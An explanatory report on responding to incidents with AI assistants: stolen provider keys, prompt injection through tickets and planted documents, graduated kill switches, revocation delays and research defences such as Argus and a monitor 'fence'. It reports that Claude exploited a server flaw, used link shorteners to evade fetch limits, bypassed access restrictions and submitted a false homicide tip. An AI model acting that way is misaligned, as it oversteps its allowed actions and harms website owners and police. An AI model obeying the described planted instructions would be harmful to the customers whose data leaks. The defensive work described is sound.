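Signals of a stolen key are easier to interpret because the shop can compare the number of model calls its application logged each day with the number the provider billed for. If the application logged 2,000 calls and the provider billed for 9,000, either someone has stolen the key or the shop has forgotten about a program that uses it. The comparison takes little work, and the shop can automate it.

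### Finding out which incident it is

Suppose a shop employee reports that "the AI is doing something odd". The cause could be stolen credentials, prompt injection, a fault at the provider, or a model acting wrongly with no attacker involved, and each needs a different response. The shop can turn off refunds while it works through these questions in order.

1. **Did the shop's application do it?** Look for a matching entry in the application's logs. If the provider or the database has a record of an action and the application doesn't, treat the credential as stolen. A gap in the logs or a forgotten test program could also explain the mismatch, but the shop should revoke the credential before ruling those out.
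2. **Did anything the model read ask for it?** Read the whole prompt, including retrieved documents, memory notes and the results of tools. If some of that text called for the action, and neither the customer's legitimate request nor the shop's instructions did, treat it as prompt injection. In the Grok attack, the instructions became readable only after the model ran code, so checking the original web page would not have been enough.
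3. **Did many unrelated sessions change at about the same time?** Send the model a fixed set of test questions and compare the answers with saved ones. OWASP recommends watching for shifts of this kind, along with delays and errors. Then check whether the shop changed its own prompt or software that day. If it didn't, the provider may have updated the model, had an outage or suffered an attack.
4. **Did the model simply choose badly?** If the other checks find nothing, compare the action with the instructions the model had. They may have allowed it, or the model may have ignored them.

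The checks start with credentials because a thief outside the application can keep running up charges or copying data even after the shop turns the assistant off. There may be more than one cause. For example, an injected session may have exposed a token, or a model update may have made an old planted document start working. The last answer is the least certain because it depends on not finding an attacker.

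Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents of this last kind. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

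In the best-documented case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

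In this case, the checks lead to the fourth question. The model's task led it to act as it did. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive but, according to Anthropic, "did not rule out form submissions". There was no attacker to lock out and no stolen key to revoke, so the remedy was to change the instructions, the limits on the tool and the monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. An owner may therefore need the same switch even when there is no attack.

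In such an incident, the website's owner would see a log of someone running commands through a software flaw. That looks like a break-in, and the owner has no access to the prompt that would explain it. Only the company running the agent can answer the second and fourth questions, so a company that lets its agents use other people's websites needs to keep logs for those websites' owners as well as for itself.

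### Deciding how serious it is

OWASP scores an incident from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) in five categories and takes the highest score as the overall severity. In symbols, S = max(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅). The shop might score two of its incidents like this:

| Category | Three customers' records emailed to an attacker | Stolen key costing $100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| How well the AI works | 2 | 1 |
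| Secrecy and accuracy of data | 3 | 1 |
| Availability of the service | 1 | 2 |
| Reputation and finances | 2 | 4 |
| Effort needed to repair it | 3 | 1 |
| Overall severity | 3 | 4 |

An average would give the emailed records 2.2 and the stolen key 1.8, ranking the more urgent incident second. Taking the maximum avoids this, because low scores in four categories can't offset a high score in the fifth. But an incident that scores 4 in one category then ranks equally with one that scores 4 in all five, so a company with several critical incidents at once needs another way to choose between them.

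The result also depends on whether the shop scores what happened or what could have happened. Meghnagi and colleagues, who cite OWASP's method, would count the data and resources the model could reach as well as what it did. Under that rule, the emailed records might score 4 for data, because the same ticket could have requested any customer's order. This is safer while the attack continues. Once the shop confirms from the logs that the attacker took only three records, it can lower the score.

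Not every injection needs this treatment. OWASP advises companies to teach staff that some successful injections don't need reporting. If a customer gets the shop's assistant to write a poem about kettles, the assistant has followed instructions it should have ignored, but a note for the developers is probably enough.

### How the published guidance compares

OWASP released its guide in July 2025, and CoSAI followed in October. In August 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the article by Meghnagi and colleagues at the consulting firm Deloitte. All three publications recommend that companies list their AI systems, log prompts and outputs, assign owners in advance, prepare ways to disable parts of a system, and practise their response.

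Definitions of an AI incident differ. OWASP includes any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to unintended harm, with or without an attacker, so the false police tip qualifies. CoSAI's list includes unexpected actions by agents and the abuse of AI services, which covers a stolen provider key. Meghnagi and colleagues define an AI security incident more narrowly, as a compromise through methods specific to AI that traditional security systems can't identify. Their definition covers prompt injection but excludes the police tip and probably the stolen key. A company that adopts it needs to make sure another playbook covers both.

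The evidence behind the advice is thin. Hostile outsiders attacked a live product in only one of the five cases in OWASP's guide, that of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. Researchers carried out the attacks on Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT's Operator agent and a mathematics program called MathGPT, and the Air Canada chatbot case involved no attacker. CoSAI relies on four academic demonstrations of attacks and the Capital One theft. Meghnagi and colleagues cite surveys, including Deloitte's finding that only 21% of organisations claim mature governance of AI agents, but no data from incidents.

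These sources show that the attacks are possible and that many companies are unprepared, but none measures whether following the guidance helps a company contain an incident faster. Their agreement is also weaker evidence because they are not independent. OWASP and CoSAI both follow NIST's stages of response, and all the sources classify attacks with ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques against AI systems from the research organisation MITRE.

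Some security teams may reasonably conclude that their existing playbooks need only small additions, and the guidance partly supports them. OWASP describes its guide as a complement to existing processes, and CoSAI leaves general incident response to the established frameworks. Despite their paper's title, Meghnagi and colleagues write that there is "no need to rebuild" the response programme. They propose extending it over 90 days, starting with an inventory and a log audit and ending with a practice exercise.

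Real incidents also support this view. Cline's attacker probably got in through a prompt injection, but the response failed because someone deleted the wrong token, a mistake that could have happened with any software. After a prompt was planted in its coding assistant, Amazon replaced credentials, removed the prompt and released a new version. An experienced team with no knowledge of language models could have done most of that work.

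But both companies were dealing with stolen publishing credentials, which ordinary playbooks handle well. Neither had to work out from conversation logs why a live assistant had emailed a customer's records to a stranger. OWASP warns that a generic plan is often insufficient for AI systems. The playbook may need few extra pages, but responders can follow them only if the application saves its prompts, numbers its traces and lets staff disable one tool at a time. The shop may need little of this if its assistant only answers questions about delivery times, but if the assistant can issue refunds and send email, developers have to build these functions before an incident, because responders can't recover a prompt that the application never saved.

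## What must be switched off in each kind of incident?

A switch can stop an attack only if the attack passes through the place where the switch acts. A malicious ticket has to pass through the shop's application, so a setting in the shop's own code can stop it. A thief who has copied the provider key never goes through that code, so the same setting has no effect. The shop therefore has to choose its switches according to the route each attack takes.

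### The switches, from broadest to narrowest

The broadest switch turns off the whole assistant. Tickets go to human staff, and the application stops calling the model, so text in a ticket or document can no longer steer it. The shop can use this switch without understanding the attack. However, every customer waits longer, and refunds or emails already in a queue may still go out.

The model route is the setting that determines which model and provider receive each request. Blocking it stops the assistant and any other product that shares the route. The shop can instead send requests to a different model. Returning to an earlier model, which CoSAI lists among its containment measures, helps if a model update caused the problem. Switching models is a poor response to an injection, because the replacement reads the same ticket and, as the Gray Swan competition showed, may well be vulnerable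 to the same attack. Customers may also get worse answers from a model that the shop hasn't tested.

With all its tools off, the assistant can no longer look up orders, pay refunds or send email. It can still write answers from the returns policy and other stored documents, but staff have to send those answers. Some injections still work because they don't need tools. For example, a planted document can still make the assistant tell customers that they have no right to a refund.

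A narrower switch turns off only the tools that write or send, which here means refunds and email. The assistant can still look up orders and draft replies, which saves staff some time. It is hard to decide which tools belong in this group. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that can fetch web pages. An email tells it to fetch an address on the attacker's server with the user's account number added to the end. Fetching a page sounds like reading, but the request sends the account number to the attacker. The shop should sort its tools by what an outsider can see or change when the assistant uses them, rather than by their names.

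Switching off outbound links and images stops leaks like EchoLeak's. When unsafe output causes an incident, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends going further and disabling any feature that displays or runs the model's output, such as web previews and scripts, until the developers have made that output safe. Customers get plainer answers without clickable links.

ChatGPT has a broad version of this switch. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that users turn on in advance to limit outgoing network requests. Browsing then uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* reports that users lose the research and agent modes, file downloads and web images in ordinary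 replies, and that search results may be out of date.

Lockdown Mode also doesn't stop the injection itself. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the mode helps prevent the final stage of a data theft, but that text planted in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that, according to OpenAI, some risk of theft through connected apps remains. So blocking images won't help the shop if its email tool is still on.

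Disabling one connector cuts the assistant off from one outside system. If the shop disables the database connector, the assistant can't fetch strangers' orders or read instructions planted in delivery notes. Refunds also stop, because the shop's code has to check each amount against the order price. The assistant can still answer general questions about delivery and returns. Meghnagi and colleagues want companies to be able to disable a connector within minutes, without redeploying the application, to avoid a full outage.

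The shop can also block a single document source, such as one supplier's manuals, though customers then get vaguer answers about that supplier's products. Blocking the source works only if the planted text is nowhere else. If the assistant has already summarised a manual in a help page, the summary may repeat the planted instruction, and blocking the manual won't remove it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, judges a clean-up by whether it covers both the unsafe item responders first found and everything derived from it.

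Turning off memory stops the assistant from reading or saving notes about customers, who then have to repeat themselves. The shop can do this without erasing the saved notes. An instruction planted in a current ticket or document still works.

Ending a session stops one conversation and inconveniences only one customer, but an attacker can file another ticket a minute later. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out that resetting a model's message history does not undo changes the agent has already made, and the same is true of ending a session. Ending the session is still safer than deleting the malicious message and continuing. Model servers store intermediate calculations to avoid processing the same text twice, and *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) shows that these can survive when an application rolls a conversation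 back, so the model may still draw on text that the application has removed.

Revoking one credential cuts off every program that uses it, so it may not be the narrowest switch. If the shop's website and its assistant share a provider key, revoking that key cuts both off from the provider. Revocation is also the only switch in this list that shuts out the thief.

### Matching the switch to the incident

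| Switch | Malicious ticket | Instructions planted in a document or order note | Stolen provider key | Stolen database token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole assistant | Stops new harm | Stops new harm, but the text stays | No effect on the thief | No effect on the thief |
| Model route | Stops it if blocked; may not if another model takes over | Same as for a ticket, and the text stays | No effect | No effect |
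| All tools | Stops actions, but not wrong answers | Stops actions, but not wrong answers | No effect | No effect |
| Tools that write or send | Stops refunds and emails | Stops refunds and emails | No effect | No effect |
| Outbound links and images | Stops leaks through displayed replies | Stops leaks through displayed replies | No effect | No effect |
| Database connector | Stops lookups of other people's orders | Stops planted order notes, but not planted documents | No effect | No effect |
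| One document source | No effect | Stops it if the text is only in that source | No effect | No effect |
| Memory | Stops notes saved from the ticket | Stops notes saved from the planted text | No effect | No effect |
| One session | Stops that conversation | Stops one conversation among many | No effect | No effect |
| Provider key, revoked | Silences the assistant until it has a new key | Silences the assistant, but the text stays | Stops the thief | No effect |
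| Database token, revoked | Stops lookups until there is a new token | Stops order notes from loading, but they stay in the database | No effect | Stops the thief |

Turning the assistant off does not stop a thief who calls the provider directly with the stolen key, but it helps confirm the theft. If no other program uses the key and the provider bills for calls made after the assistant was turned off, someone else is making them.

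Revoking the provider key does not remove planted text, because the key only identifies who is paying for the model and has no effect on what goes into the prompt. Suppose a supplier's manual contains an instruction to copy customers' details into every reply. The shop revokes the key on Monday, and the problem may seem solved because the assistant stops working and the leak stops. On Tuesday the shop installs a new key. When a customer next asks about that supplier's kettle, the application retrieves the same manual, and the model receives the same instruction.

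In one of CoSAI's sample playbooks, what to switch off depends on how the injection arrived. If a user typed it, the response is to suspend that session and have a person review it. If it came from a retrieved web page or document, the response is to filter or remove that content. If it was in the agent's own configuration, as in the Amazon Q attack, the response is to take the whole agent offline. This scheme is sensible once the organization knows how the injection arrived, but it may not know that in the first minutes.

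### A malicious ticket, step by step

At 14:00, an alert shows that the assistant, while handling one ticket, looked up three other customers' orders and emailed them to the ticket's author. Nobody knows yet whether other tickets contain the same instructions. The sequence below matters more than the times, which are illustrative.

1. At 14:00, the operator starts an automatic copy of the session log, the memory notes, the system prompt and the current switch settings. The copy goes to storage that the assistant can't alter. It runs in the background, and nobody waits for it to finish.
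2. At 14:01, the operator turns off refunds, email, and outbound links and images. The records left by email, and another ticket could take the same route. This step comes before any attempt to block the attacker's account, because the attacker may have several. The assistant now only drafts replies for staff to check.
3. At 14:03, the operator ends the attacker's sessions and holds queued refunds and emails. The application accepted those jobs before the tools went off, so they may run without checking the switch. If a refund's status is unclear, staff ask the payment system whether it went through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that repeating such a request blindly creates a duplicate.
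4. At 14:06, staff search the session log for credentials. If the database token appeared anywhere in the session, they revoke it immediately, since the attacker may now be using it outside the application. If it didn't, they leave it alone, because staff need order lookups to check the assistant's drafts.
5. At 14:10, staff quarantine the ticket and any notes saved from it. The application can no longer read them, but investigators can.

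Staff then check for other lookups of orders that didn't belong to the ticket's author. If several unrelated customers triggered them, the injected instructions are probably in a shared document or an order note. Unless staff can quickly identify that document or note, they should turn off the whole assistant.

### A leaked provider key, step by step

At 09:00, the shop notices that the provider has billed it for thousands of calls that its application never made.

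1. At 09:00, the operator revokes the key, because nothing else stops the thief. This also silences the assistant. Installing a new key first would avoid the interruption, but if that took ten minutes, it would cost about $700 at the worst rate Google has reported. A shop with a spare key already in place can switch over and revoke the old one almost at once.
2. At 09:01, the operator turns the assistant off with its flag. The thief won't notice, but customers will reach the staff queue instead of an error message.
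3. At 09:03, staff check the provider account for unfamiliar keys, users and spending limits, and end every other login. They also cancel any batches of requests waiting to run, since a batch that the provider accepted earlier may not depend on the key any longer.
4. At 09:10, staff download the usage records and save a copy of the page or file that exposed the key. This evidence can wait ten minutes because the provider holds most of it. The shop should find out beforehand whether those records remain available after it revokes a key.
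5. At 09:20, staff close the leak. If the key allowed changes to files stored with the provider, they also quarantine any that the assistant reads, in case the thief planted instructions in them.

The shop should install a new key only after that. The same sequence applies to a stolen database token, but the shop has even less time to act, and staff have to check the order notes for planted text before the assistant reads them again.

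### When speed outranks evidence

CoSAI calls for making forensic copies before containment, and Microsoft puts containment before investigation. The two are mostly compatible in practice, because copying a log takes seconds and is not an investigation. Microsoft also expects the investigation to start while containment is still under way.

Acting quickly conflicts with preserving evidence when the evidence is slow to copy or when the switch itself destroys some of it. Speed should come first if data or money is leaving and the shop can't get it back. If a thief is copying the customer database, the shop should revoke the token immediately, even if that closes the live connection that investigators wanted to watch. Losing part of the record makes the investigation harder, but waiting lets the thief copy more customers' data.

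Once the harm has paused, responders should save the evidence before deleting anything. A planted note can do nothing after the shop has turned memory off, so there is no reason to delete it before copying it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends quarantining an unsafe item and recording where it came from before deleting it, so that the repair doesn't erase evidence investigators need.

The minimum standard in Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* is that a team should be able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without knowing the root cause. At Google's worst rate, a stolen provider key would cost about $4,200 in that hour, which many companies could survive. An hour is far too long to leave a stolen database token active, so the shop needs a separate time target for each switch.

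### Withdrawing tools before the model reads

All these steps begin after an attack has started. A formal result from November 2026 by Dongol, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, concerns a switch that acts earlier, in agents that follow a fixed plan. A trusted component turns the user's request into a list of steps before the agent reads anything an outsider might have written. A monitor then allows or refuses each tool call.

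Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys planted instructions. Suppose an attacker can use an injection to tell which of two possible values of a secret, such as two account numbers, the real agent holds. The real agent is "relatively secure" if, in every such case, some input would also let the attacker tell the two values apart through the reference agent. Injections then reveal no distinctions that the task itself couldn't reveal.

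The standard permits disclosures that the user intended. If Alice has told her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains her password reset code is a leak, but one that obtains her calendar is not, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained it too.

The main theorem concerns what Dongol calls a fence. If the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The proof relies on a simple idea. The monitor silently refuses each injected call, so the attacker sees only what the reference agent would have shown. A computer checked the proof, along with verdicts on 25 small example agents. The theorem has several conditions:

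- A trusted program carries out the plan, and every tool call and every reading of untrusted text goes through the monitor.
- Each injection makes one tool call. An injected program that changes the agent's stored data can still cause a leak.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, which can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their exact timing or the refused calls. A difference in the number of messages alone does not count as a leak.
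- The agent eventually finishes. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the theorem also requires that the model can't keep obeying injections forever.

How much an agent loses when a monitor withdraws its tools depends on the task. An agent that only has to summarise an email loses nothing, because it needs no tools after reading it. An assistant that must reply to the email can't do so if the monitor has withdrawn the tool for sending. The shop's assistant needs all three of its tools after reading the ticket, so withdrawing them all would leave it able to do very little. The security standard doesn't measure this loss. As Dongol notes, a monitor that refuses every call meets the standard, so developers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

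The theorem also doesn't cover the shop's current assistant, because its model chooses each tool call and there is no fixed plan to compare the calls with. It doesn't cover harmful actions that leak nothing, such as an undeserved refund, either. The theorem supports a way of designing agents, but it doesn't show that an emergency switch would work on an existing one.

Dongol's comparison of three agents that withdraw the sending tool at different points shows why timing matters. The first withdrew it after reading both the email and a secret, so an injection could make it send the secret before then. The second withdrew it after reading the email but before reading the secret, and could still leak data left in its memory from earlier work. Only the third, which withdrew the tool before reading the email, was secure. An operator who turns off the email tool after seeing a suspicious lookup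 is also too late, because this stops the next email but not one already sent.

Restoring the tools requires as much care as switching them off. In one example, the agent regained its sending tool on the user's next request, while the malicious email was still in the conversation, and it leaked data. Dongol's rule is to restore tools only in a new session, after everything the model retained has been cleared.

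The agent can still reply after reading if a person approves the exact message. If Alice only approves the use of the email tool, an injection can use her approval first to send something else, and the monitor then refuses her own reply. For the shop, a button labelled "allow email" is therefore much weaker than one that shows staff the full text and the recipient. Even exact approval leaves a small gap, because an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether a secret matches the approved reply.

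### Stopping only the offending process

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, describes Argus, a defence for agents that run commands on a computer. Argus operates in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program has to go through the kernel to open a file or contact another computer, however the attacker worded the injection.

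Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and a file in the project contains an instruction to upload the user's cloud password. Argus has already identified from the request which files and addresses the task needs. When the agent starts a program to upload the password, Argus holds the connection before any data leaves. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and a separate language model judges the rest. Argus then kills the upload program and anything it started. The agent gets a failed-command error and goes back to fixing the test. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the whole session.

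Kashyap and colleagues tested it with 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless tasks. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

| Model | Attacks that failed without Argus | Attacks that failed with Argus | Harmless tasks that raised an alarm | User tasks completed with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.7% | 61.1% | 0% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 72.1% | 4.7% | 98.4% |
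| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9% | 100% | 0% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 43.2% | 63.1% | 27.9% | 97.6% |

The average with Argus was 74.1%, but that includes attacks the model itself refused. The average without Argus was about 45.5%, so the defence added roughly 29 percentage points.

Argus worked best against attacks that ran commands or stole credentials. It did much worse against instructions in files, search results and web pages, because the actions they caused look much like ordinary work. On every model except Claude Opus 4.7, only 20% to 46.7% of those attacks failed. Some attacks tried to shut Argus down first, and none succeeded.

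The best argument for stopping only one command is that false alarms then do little harm. Argus raised an alarm in more than a quarter of GLM-5.2's harmless tasks, yet the share of tasks the model completed fell only from 98.4% to 97.6%. Each mistaken intervention stopped one command, and the agent found another way to do the task. CaMeL, a defence that tracks where data came from and checks each tool call, stopped 54.8% of the attacks on GPT-5.1 but reduced the share of tasks completed to 77%.

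With GPT-5.1, nearly four in ten attacks still succeeded, so a company that runs Argus would still need broader switches. The shop's assistant would benefit less than a coding agent because it runs no commands, and a fraudulent refund would go through the same permitted connection to the payment system as an honest one. Kashyap and colleagues exclude attacks that use only authorised operations.

### Repairing the damage from inside the agent

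*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, February 2026) describes an agent that tries to repair the effects of a harmful action as well as stop it. The agent checks its latest action against rules written in plain language. One rule covers copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If the agent finds it has done this, it deletes the copy, looks for other exposed files and ends the original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

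Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all running on GPT-5. Adding up their results by category gives these totals:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | New rule would block a repeat | Average time to detect | Average time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 in repairable categories | 535 | 6.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
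| Acts in a simulated home | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 | 8.6 seconds | 22.2 seconds |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 | 11.7 seconds | 25.9 seconds |

Every rate is above 90%, but the repair figure for code covers only seven of the 25 categories. Xiao and colleagues did not score repairs in the other 18, which include deleting files and posting sensitive ones online, because the agent couldn't undo the harm. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, although the browser agent completed only eight of the 35 it was given. The checks made harmless tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

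These results are better evidence about risky work in general than about hostile text. Most of the tests gave the agent a dangerous task, whereas an injection would also try to influence the agent's judgement. Since AIR relies on the same agent to decide whether it has done something wrong, a successful injection might convince the agent that nothing is wrong. In the shop, AIR might detect within seconds that an email contained strangers' records, and its new rule might block the next such ticket, but it could not recall the email.

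### Full shutdown first, or graduated containment?

Some responders would turn everything off and narrow the shutdown later, while others would start with the smallest switch that fits the incident. Meghnagi and colleagues favour preparing a graduated plan for each AI system, but concede that a full shutdown may be safest for an assistant that serves customers.

The argument for full shutdown is that a company knows little at the start of an incident. The shop may have found only one of twenty malicious tickets, or blamed a ticket for instructions that came from a document. Choosing a narrow switch therefore means guessing the attacker's route. An operator under pressure can also pick the wrong switch from a list of ten, while a single switch for the whole assistant is hard to misuse.

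Supporters of graduated containment point out that a full shutdown disrupts service for every customer. An attacker can also exploit a defence that overreacts. Kashyap and colleagues chose to kill single processes partly because ending the whole session would let an attacker use injections to force restarts at will. Similarly, if one strange ticket always shuts down the shop's assistant, anyone with a grudge can disable it repeatedly by sending more of them.

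The disagreement is largely about how likely the narrow switch is to miss the attacker's route. Let p be that probability, L the loss per hour if it misses, and C the extra cost per hour of turning everything off. Full shutdown is cheaper when p × L is greater than C. If shutting down the whole assistant costs the shop an extra $400 an hour and a continuing attack would cost $5,000 an hour, full shutdown is cheaper whenever p is above 8%. Few operators could be more than 92% sure of the route in the first few minutes, though they might be an hour later, after reading the logs.

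That favours starting with a broad shutdown and narrowing it as evidence comes in, at least for an assistant that can move money or reveal records. For the shop, a reasonable first step is to turn off outbound links, images and every tool that writes or sends. This closes the known ways for money and data to leave, and the assistant can still help staff with drafts. If anything suspicious happens after that, or if staff can't tell how the instructions got in, the shop should turn the whole assistant off. A chatbot that only answers questions about delivery times has a much smaller L, so removing one bad document may be enough.

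None of this reasoning applies to a stolen key, which the shop should revoke at once before deciding about the assistant.

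## How fast must the switch act, and who or what should trigger it?

Revoking a stolen key takes some time, even when an organization acts immediately. Somebody has to notice the theft (detection), decide what to do (decision) and operate the switch (action), and then the change has to reach every computer that enforces it (propagation). The time to containment is the total time these four steps take.

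### What each minute costs

The cost of delay is easiest to calculate for a stolen model-provider key. Sugue reports a bill of almost $1 million. If it built up within eight hours, the victim was losing about $2,000 a minute. The times below are illustrative.

| How the response goes | Detection | Decision | Action | Propagation | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm goes off and the operator may act alone | 5 min | 1 min | 1 min | 3 min | 10 min | About $20,000 |
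| The same alarm, but the operator has to reach a manager first | 5 min | 41 min | 1 min | 3 min | 50 min | About $100,000 |
| Nobody notices until someone looks at the bill | 225 min | 10 min | 2 min | 3 min | 4 hours | About $500,000 |

A slow theft that goes unnoticed can cost as much as a fast one. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes a theft from METR, the independent evaluator. A flaw in an application built with AI had silently disabled its login check and left it open to the internet for several days. The attacker asked an agent in the application for its model-provider key, then used up METR's credits over three weeks. METR often runs tests that use huge numbers of tokens, so the extra use didn't stand out.

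The average loss was only about $20 a minute. At that rate, revoking the key half an hour sooner would have saved METR $600, while noticing the theft a week sooner would have saved about $200,000. An owner should therefore find out which of the four parts takes longest before paying for a faster switch.

### When the harm comes first

This arithmetic doesn't apply to stolen data, because most of the harm may come from the first request. In the shop's false-notice case, the assistant looked up and emailed three strangers' orders within seconds. An operator who responded in ten minutes could protect other customers but not those three. A thief who has the database token and can read 1,000 records a second can copy the records of 50,000 customers in 50 seconds.

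Milburn (2026) reports that Unit 42 reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that the time attackers took to get data out had fallen from five hours to about 72 minutes. Those were intrusions of all kinds, and intruders often have to search a network for something worth taking. An attacker who controls the shop's assistant can skip that search because the assistant is already connected to the customer database.

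For data theft, then, the shop has to rely on limits set before the attack. Its code can block lookups of orders that don't belong to the ticket's author and hold any email that contains another customer's details.

### Why "off" takes time to arrive

Checking a central server for the current flags before every ticket would slow the application down, so each of the shop's servers may keep its own copy and refresh it, say, every 30 seconds. After the kill switch is used, a server goes on issuing refunds until its next refresh. An app on a customer's phone may refresh its flags only when the customer opens it.

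The shop can avoid most of this delay by checking the flag on its own servers immediately before it sends a refund or email. This also stops jobs already waiting in a queue, as long as the program that runs them checks the flag again for each one.

Credentials have a similar problem because large cloud providers keep copies of their access records on many computers, and a deletion reaches some copies later than others. Engineers call this eventual consistency. Three sources have measured the delay: Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*, and kabinet's *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*.

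| What the tester deleted, disabled or restricted | How long access continued | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google API key | About 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of 16 | Leon |
| Google's newer type of Gemini key | About 1 minute | Leon |
| Key for a Google service account, which a program uses | About 5 seconds | Leon |
| Amazon user's permissions | About 4 seconds | Agavriloae |
| Microsoft user account | About 9 seconds in one test and 14 in another | kabinet |
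| Alibaba Cloud user's permissions | About 6 seconds | kabinet |

Leon, who works for the security company Aikido, ran ten trials over two days. In each, Leon's team created a Google key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had worked for several minutes. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. A thief can repeat the requests that fail, and Leon could not rule out that sending requests faster would find a server that still accepted the key for longer.

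Google tells owners on its deletion page that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests". Leon reported the delay, and Google closed the report as "won't fix". At $2,000 a minute, 16 minutes of full access would cost $32,000 after the owner had deleted the key. Leon advises owners to treat the deletion of a Google key as a 30-minute operation and to watch for successful requests during that time. Bitdefender advises responders to disable the affected service as well as delete the key.

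Bills can also keep rising after the owner acts. PPC Land mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in the 20 minutes after they deleted every key, which fits Leon's measurements. Tom's Hardware cites a user in Japan whose bill went from $44,000 to $128,000 after they paused the service. Some of that increase may have been earlier use that had not yet been billed. The request log is therefore more reliable than the bill for checking whether the thief still has access.

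Even a four-second delay matters if the thief has administrator rights. According to Agavriloae, an intruder watching for new restrictions can remove one before it takes effect. Amazon has fixed one version of this problem, in which a deleted key could still create new keys, but had not fixed the others when Agavriloae wrote. The remedy is to first apply an organisation-level block, which the intruder's account can't change, and then delete the keys.

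### Continuous access evaluation

Many access tokens can also outlive a revocation because the service that receives them checks their expiry time and digital signature without contacting the issuer. This saves time on every request, but if an administrator disables the account, a token already issued still works until it expires, often about an hour later.

Continuous access evaluation shortens that wait. In Microsoft's version, the login service, Entra, notifies other services of important changes, such as an administrator disabling an account. Those services then reject the account's tokens even if they have not expired, and the user or program has to log in again.

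In kabinet's first Microsoft test, a disabled user could still make requests for about nine seconds before the service rejected the token. In the second, the user re-enabled the account, but the old token stopped working anyway. According to Microsoft's documentation, which kabinet cites, the delay can be up to 15 minutes. The feature works only where both the service and the program calling it support it, so the shop should check whether its customer database supports it. If it doesn't, a short token lifetime is the best substitute.

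### Limits that need no decision

Some controls limit a loss even if nobody is awake. The spending cap is the most easily misunderstood of these because owners confuse it with a billing alert. A hard cap stops the service when spending reaches a threshold, while an alert only sends an email and leaves the service running.

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists Google's Gemini API among the services that an owner can cap. Google emails the owner when spending reaches 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap, and pauses the service at 100%. Google Cloud warns that enforcement "isn't instantaneous" because usage takes time to reach the billing system, and that the owner pays for anything above the cap. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts the delay at about ten minutes for a similar cap on individual projects.

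A thief can then spend up to roughly the cap plus r × d, where r is the spending rate and d is the delay. With a $1,500 cap, a ten-minute delay and spending of $2,000 a minute, the shop could owe $21,500. The thief would reach the cap in 45 seconds, so all three emails might arrive together, after most of the money had gone.

Google lifts the pause at the start of the next month. If the shop hasn't revoked the stolen key by then, the thief gets a fresh allowance.

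A provider's cap may also be far too high to protect a small company. Google raises a customer's limit based on total spending and the age of the account, according to its *Gemini API* billing guidance, and Bitdefender reports that the higher limits run from $20,000 to $100,000 or more. A thief's spending might therefore help raise the victim's limit. That would fit the complaints in Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills* (2026), where several customers say that automated systems raised their limits during an attack, in some cases to $100,000. Tom's Hardware describes a customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 cap who woke up to an $18,000 bill.

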